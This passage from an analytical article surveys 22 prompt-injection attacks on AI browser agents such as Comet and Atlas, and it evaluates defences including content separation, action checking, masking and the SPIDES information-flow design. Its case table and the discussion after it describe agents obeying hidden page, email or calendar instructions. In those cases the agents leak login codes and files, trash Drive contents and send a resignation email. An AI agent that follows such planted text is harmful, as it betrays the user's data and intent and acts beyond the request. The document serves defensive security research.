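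| False CAPTCHA, Comet | Hidden page text | Asked Comet to handle a message | Clicking | File download | Stopping at a CAPTCHA | No |
| Fake refund page, Comet | None | Asked for a refund | Login details | Fake login page | Recognising the scam's fourth version | No injection |
| CometJacking, Comet | Question in a link | Clicked the link | Memory and connectors | Program sending encoded data | Waiting for the user; scanning outgoing data | Yes |
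| HashJack, Comet | Link text after the # | Opened the link, asked a question | Bank page on screen | Web address | Removing the text after the # | Yes |
| Fake upgrade notice, Comet | Image description in a document | Asked about the document | None | Link to a fake payment page | Removing an outsider's link from the answer | No |
| Screenshot, Comet | Faint text in an image | Asked about a screenshot | Perplexity login | Web address | Separating image text from the request | Yes |
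| Local files, Comet | Calendar invitation | Asked to accept a meeting | Files on the computer | Web address | Blocking file addresses | Yes |
| 1Password, Comet | Calendar invitation | Asked to accept a meeting | Unlocked password vault | Web address; changed password | Keeping the agent out of the vault | Yes |
| Drive deletion, Comet | Email | Asked Comet to do tasks from email | Gmail and Drive connectors | Files moved to the trash | Approval before a mass deletion | No |
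| Extension interface, Comet | Malicious extension | Installed the extension | Interface for starting programs | Ransomware | Limiting the interface (disputed) | No |
| Opened page, Fellou | Visible page text | Asked to open the page | Gmail login | Web address | Separating page text from the request | Yes |
| Transparent text, Opera Neon | Hidden page text | Asked for a summary | Opera login | Request to attacker's server | Separating page text from the request | Yes |
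| Google Doc, Atlas | Grey text in a document | Asked for a summary | None | Altered answer | Separating document text from the request | No |
| Clipboard, Atlas | None | Gave the agent a task, pasted later | Shared clipboard | Phishing link | Separating the two clipboards | No |
| Tainted Memories, ChatGPT | Forged request to memory | Clicked a link, later asked for code | ChatGPT login | Script the user might run | Protection against forged requests | No |
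| Malformed address, Atlas | Omnibox | Pasted it and pressed Enter | Web browsing | Unwanted site opened | Rejecting a broken address | No |
| Resignation email, Atlas | Email | Asked for an out-of-office reply | Mailbox | Resignation sent | Separating email text from the request | No |
| Embedded page, Atlas | Hidden text in the embedded page | Asked for a summary | Page on screen | Attacker's form | Separating embedded content from the main page | If the main page is private |

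### Where the lethal trifecta fits

Nine of the 22 cases fit fully, and seven of those nine are attacks on Comet. The embedded page is the only attack on Atlas that comes close. This doesn't show that Atlas was safer, because researchers published four of the six Atlas cases within a week of its launch, while they had months to build longer attacks on Comet. OpenAI's automated attacker later found ways to lead the Atlas agent through many steps.

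Willison's warning covers only stolen data. The email that got the browser to empty a Google Drive and the one that got it to send a resignation would have hurt the user without giving the attacker any secrets. A vendor could block every route for stealing data and still leave users exposed to these attacks.

Guardio's fake shop had everything the attack needed: a saved card, a page written by a fraudster and a checkout form. The shop contained no planted instruction, so the useful precaution would have been to withhold the saved card.

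### Whose words the model receives

After their second round of findings, Chaikin and Sahib traced their attacks to a common fault. The browser combines the user's words and web content in one prompt without clearly separating them, then lets the model take powerful actions. That fault is present in 14 of the 22 cases.

In what Zenity Labs calls "intent collision", the agent then merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan. It can work towards accepting a meeting while also searching the user's files. An attacker only has to make the harmful steps look like part of the agent's task.

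The shared prompt only partly explains two of the 14 cases. Guardio's CAPTCHA also relied on a false claim, and in Straiker's Drive attack, the user had asked Comet to carry out tasks found in email.

CometJacking, Tainted Memories and the malformed-address attack have a different cause. In each, software treated an attacker's text as the user's own, so marking web content as untrusted would not have helped. The fake system reminder in Zenity's calendar invitation also imitated a trusted source, but correctly labeling the invitation as untrusted content could have exposed it.

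These three attacks also began with faults that programmers can fix without changing the model: an ordinary web flaw in Tainted Memories, a parsing error in the omnibox, and a link in CometJacking that automatically submitted the question it contained.

### What the agent could reach and where it could send it

In six cases, the user asked only for a summary or an answer, but the agent opened another address or submitted a form: the audit exploits, the Reddit comment, HashJack, the screenshot, Opera Neon and the embedded page. The Fellou case is similar, except that the user asked only to open one page. Removing the agent's tools for opening other addresses and submitting forms during such requests would have stopped these attacks with little inconvenience to most users. It would not have stopped the Google Doc attack or the fake upgrade notice, which changed only the agent's answer.

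Comet already had one limit of this kind. According to LayerX, routine tasks such as summarising a page could use page data but not the assistant's memory of the user. CometJacking got around this because the link itself contained an instruction to consult that memory.

In nine other cases, the user wanted the agent to do something, so it needed tools, and the question is which ones. Accepting a meeting, for example, requires a click in the calendar but no access to local files or a password vault.

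In six cases, the agent could get the stolen data because the user was already logged in: the audit exploits, the Reddit comment, the screenshot, 1Password, Fellou and Neon. Zenity Labs compares a hijacked agent to an insider with the user's access, against whom defences designed to stop outsiders, such as 1Password's Secret Key, are not enough.

Not every attack depended on logins. CometJacking and the Drive attack used connectors the user had deliberately set up, and the agent could read local files without a login. Running the agent logged out would have protected the accounts, but instructions on an ordinary web page could still have led it to the files.

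Six of the nine attacks that fully fit the trifecta sent data out in a web address. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the earlier data-stealing attacks on AI assistants, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This is harder in a browser, whose main job is to open addresses. Even a strict block on unfamiliar websites would not have stopped Brave's Reddit attack, which published the login code on a site the user had chosen to visit.

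### How often fixes were incomplete

Researchers published evidence of a bypassed fix in only two cases. Brave found that Perplexity's repair of the Reddit flaw was incomplete, and Zenity got around Perplexity's first block on local files. Most of the other fixes have no published retest, so the table can't show how common such bypasses are.

The two failures also differ in how fully they can be fixed. *Building Browser Agents* argues that detecting suspicious text usually makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not eliminate the whole class of attacks, and that even a small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. Rewording will therefore remain a problem for any defence that depends on interpreting text. Zenity's bypass of the file block exploited a gap in ordinary code, which a programmer can close.

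### What Brave's four proposals would have changed

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes to agentic browsers when they published the Reddit attack. The table also applies these changes to the other cases. The results are inferences from how the attacks worked, since nobody has tested the changes against every attack.

| Proposal | Cases it would probably have stopped | Cases it would have missed | Cost in use |
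|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the user's text from page text | Most hidden-text attacks, if the model respected the separation | Fake shop, CometJacking, malformed address, Tainted Memories, clipboard | Almost none if the browser only adds labels |
| Check each action against the request | Reddit comment, HashJack, screenshot, Fellou, Neon, both Zenity attacks | Fake shop, CometJacking, malformed address, probably the Drive deletion | Delays and some blocked legitimate steps |
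| Require confirmation of sensitive actions | Reddit reply, Drive deletion, resignation, 1Password takeover | Data sent in web addresses, altered answers | Interruptions |
| Isolate agentic browsing | Attacks during summaries; CometJacking and the malformed address if only the user could start the agent | Calendar and email attacks where the user wanted an agent | An extra step before the agent can act |

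Separating the text with labels helps only if the model takes the labels into account, so Chaikin and Sahib also want an independent check on what the model tries to do. Such a check could flag an agent that opens the Documents folder in response to a request to accept a meeting. It would be less useful against CometJacking, where the attacker wrote what appeared to be the user's request.

The checker also has to resist manipulation by the page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chrome keeps web content from its checker and hides embedded pages from the agent if they come from sites unrelated to the task. The second measure should stop an attack like the University of Washington's, but it could also hide something the user needs, such as a booking form run by another company.

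Brave gives the example of asking the user for confirmation immediately before the agent sends an email. A user who approves at the start of a task knows little about what the agent will later write. Zenity Labs warns that people who see frequent requests may start approving them without thinking. The browser could ask for confirmation only before rare and serious actions, but most of the stolen data left through addresses the agent opened, and the browser can't ask about every one of those.

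Isolation would have stopped the widest range of attacks on reading tasks. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser needs access to email to summarise a Reddit discussion, and want users to be unable to enter the agent's mode by accident. Someone who only wants a summary would lose little. But a user who starts the agent to answer invitations has already left the protected mode, so isolation needs to be combined with limits on what the agent can access for each task.

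### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Some researchers have tried to build agents that stay safe even when a model follows an injection. Many of their designs use the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the task and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. Software passes information between the two models in a restricted form.

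*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this pattern to agents that operate a computer. The planner writes the whole plan, including alternative branches, before anything on the screen can influence it. A separate model answers the plan's questions from screenshots, and the run stops if a verifier detects an attack. A hidden comment can't add a step, such as opening Gmail, but it might still influence which branch the agent takes. The planner also has to predict what the pages will contain without seeing them, which Nikolić and colleagues consider a serious limit on flexibility.

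Untrusted Content Masking is a design that lets the agent see the trusted parts of a page and replaces the rest with placeholders such as "user comment". If the agent needs information about a hidden comment, it queries an isolated model whose output is limited to a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. An attacker can make that output false but can't use it to pass a new instruction to the agent.

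Nikolić and colleagues tested the masking on ten websites they had built, with ten tasks on each. Half the tasks required information from untrusted text. Three models completed about as many tasks with the masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15 per cent of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less to read. A separate test used strengthened attacks from WASP, an existing set of attacks on web agents, and none succeeded.

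The design suits Zenity's invitation well, because an agent can accept a meeting without reading its description. It suits Brave's Reddit case less well, because a useful summary of a discussion can't consist of numbers and yes-or-no answers. In a test on the software site GitLab, the researchers let the isolated model return ordinary text if the user approved it first, and the agent could then complete the tasks that masking had prevented. But for a long Reddit thread, approving the text might require the user to read much of what they wanted the agent to summarise.

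Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, also control where information can go. Their method, called information-flow control, works as follows:

1. The user lists websites whose operators they trust.
2. Those operators label parts of their pages to show whether they vouch for the text and who may read it.
3. The browser hides untrusted and confidential text from the agent, which can refer to it without seeing it.
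4. If the agent asks to see hidden text, the restrictions on that text apply to everything it does afterwards.
5. Before each action, software checks whether untrusted text could have influenced an important step on a trusted site, and whether any data is going somewhere that isn't allowed to receive it. If so, it asks the user.

In the attack Brave disclosed, the login code would carry a label allowing only the user and perhaps Perplexity to read it. The software would then ask the user before letting the agent post the code on Reddit, even if the agent had followed every hidden instruction. The same rule covers web addresses, so it could have interrupted most of the thefts from Comet.

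Zverev and colleagues compared their design with masking and with SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data moves between sites. They built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the attacker could choose a model's output whenever the model read untrusted text.

| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, in Nikolić and colleagues' tests | 0% | Similar task completion on custom sites; up to 1.84 times the cost |
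| Masking, in the SPIDES test | 4.6–6.8% | Fewer tasks completed than with SPIDES |
| SOPGuard, in the SPIDES test | 53.2–73.2% | Needs approval for transfers between sites |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% of tasks completed |

Masking did worse in the SPIDES test because the attacker could falsify the isolated model's answers and masking doesn't restrict where private data goes. SOPGuard doesn't stop harm within a single site, such as posting a user's account details in a public comment. Zverev and colleagues built the test around the threats their own design addresses, which gives that design an advantage. But Egor Zverev was also a joint first author of the masking paper, so the comparison isn't simply between rival teams.

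With SPIDES, 14 to 33 per cent of ordinary tasks failed, depending on the model. The models might have failed some of these tasks without restrictions, so the figures are an upper limit on the failures SPIDES caused. When the researchers held all three designs to the same security standard and allowed up to eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed the most tasks with every model.

SPIDES's zero per cent attack success rate also depends on conditions that several of the cases don't meet. Zverev and colleagues exclude forged web requests, so SPIDES would not have protected ChatGPT's memory. It reads a text description of each page and cannot label words inside a screenshot. It also trusts the user's request, which CometJacking forged, although the rule on outgoing data might still have caught the theft.

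The labels may be the greatest practical obstacle. If a trusted site hasn't added any, SPIDES treats all its text as trustworthy and public. On Reddit, that would include the attacker's comment. If the user leaves Reddit off the trusted list, SPIDES treats the whole site as untrusted, but its guarantees hold only if the user has no account there.

Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 labelling rules were enough for each of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, so the work is manageable for a large site. They also had a language model infer the labels from a page's structure without reading its text, and its labels largely matched those chosen by people. But one wrong label can expose the agent to an attacker's text. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) is designed to limit the damage from such mistakes by generating labels for each task and allowing later changes only to reduce permissions. The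 paper reports far fewer successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

In March 2026, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* listed information-flow control among the critical defences that web agents lacked entirely. Perplexity's block on local files applies the same principle on a smaller scale, because it restricts the agent regardless of the model's output. Applying it to email and shopping is harder, since the browser must send out some private data and identify which recipients the user intended.
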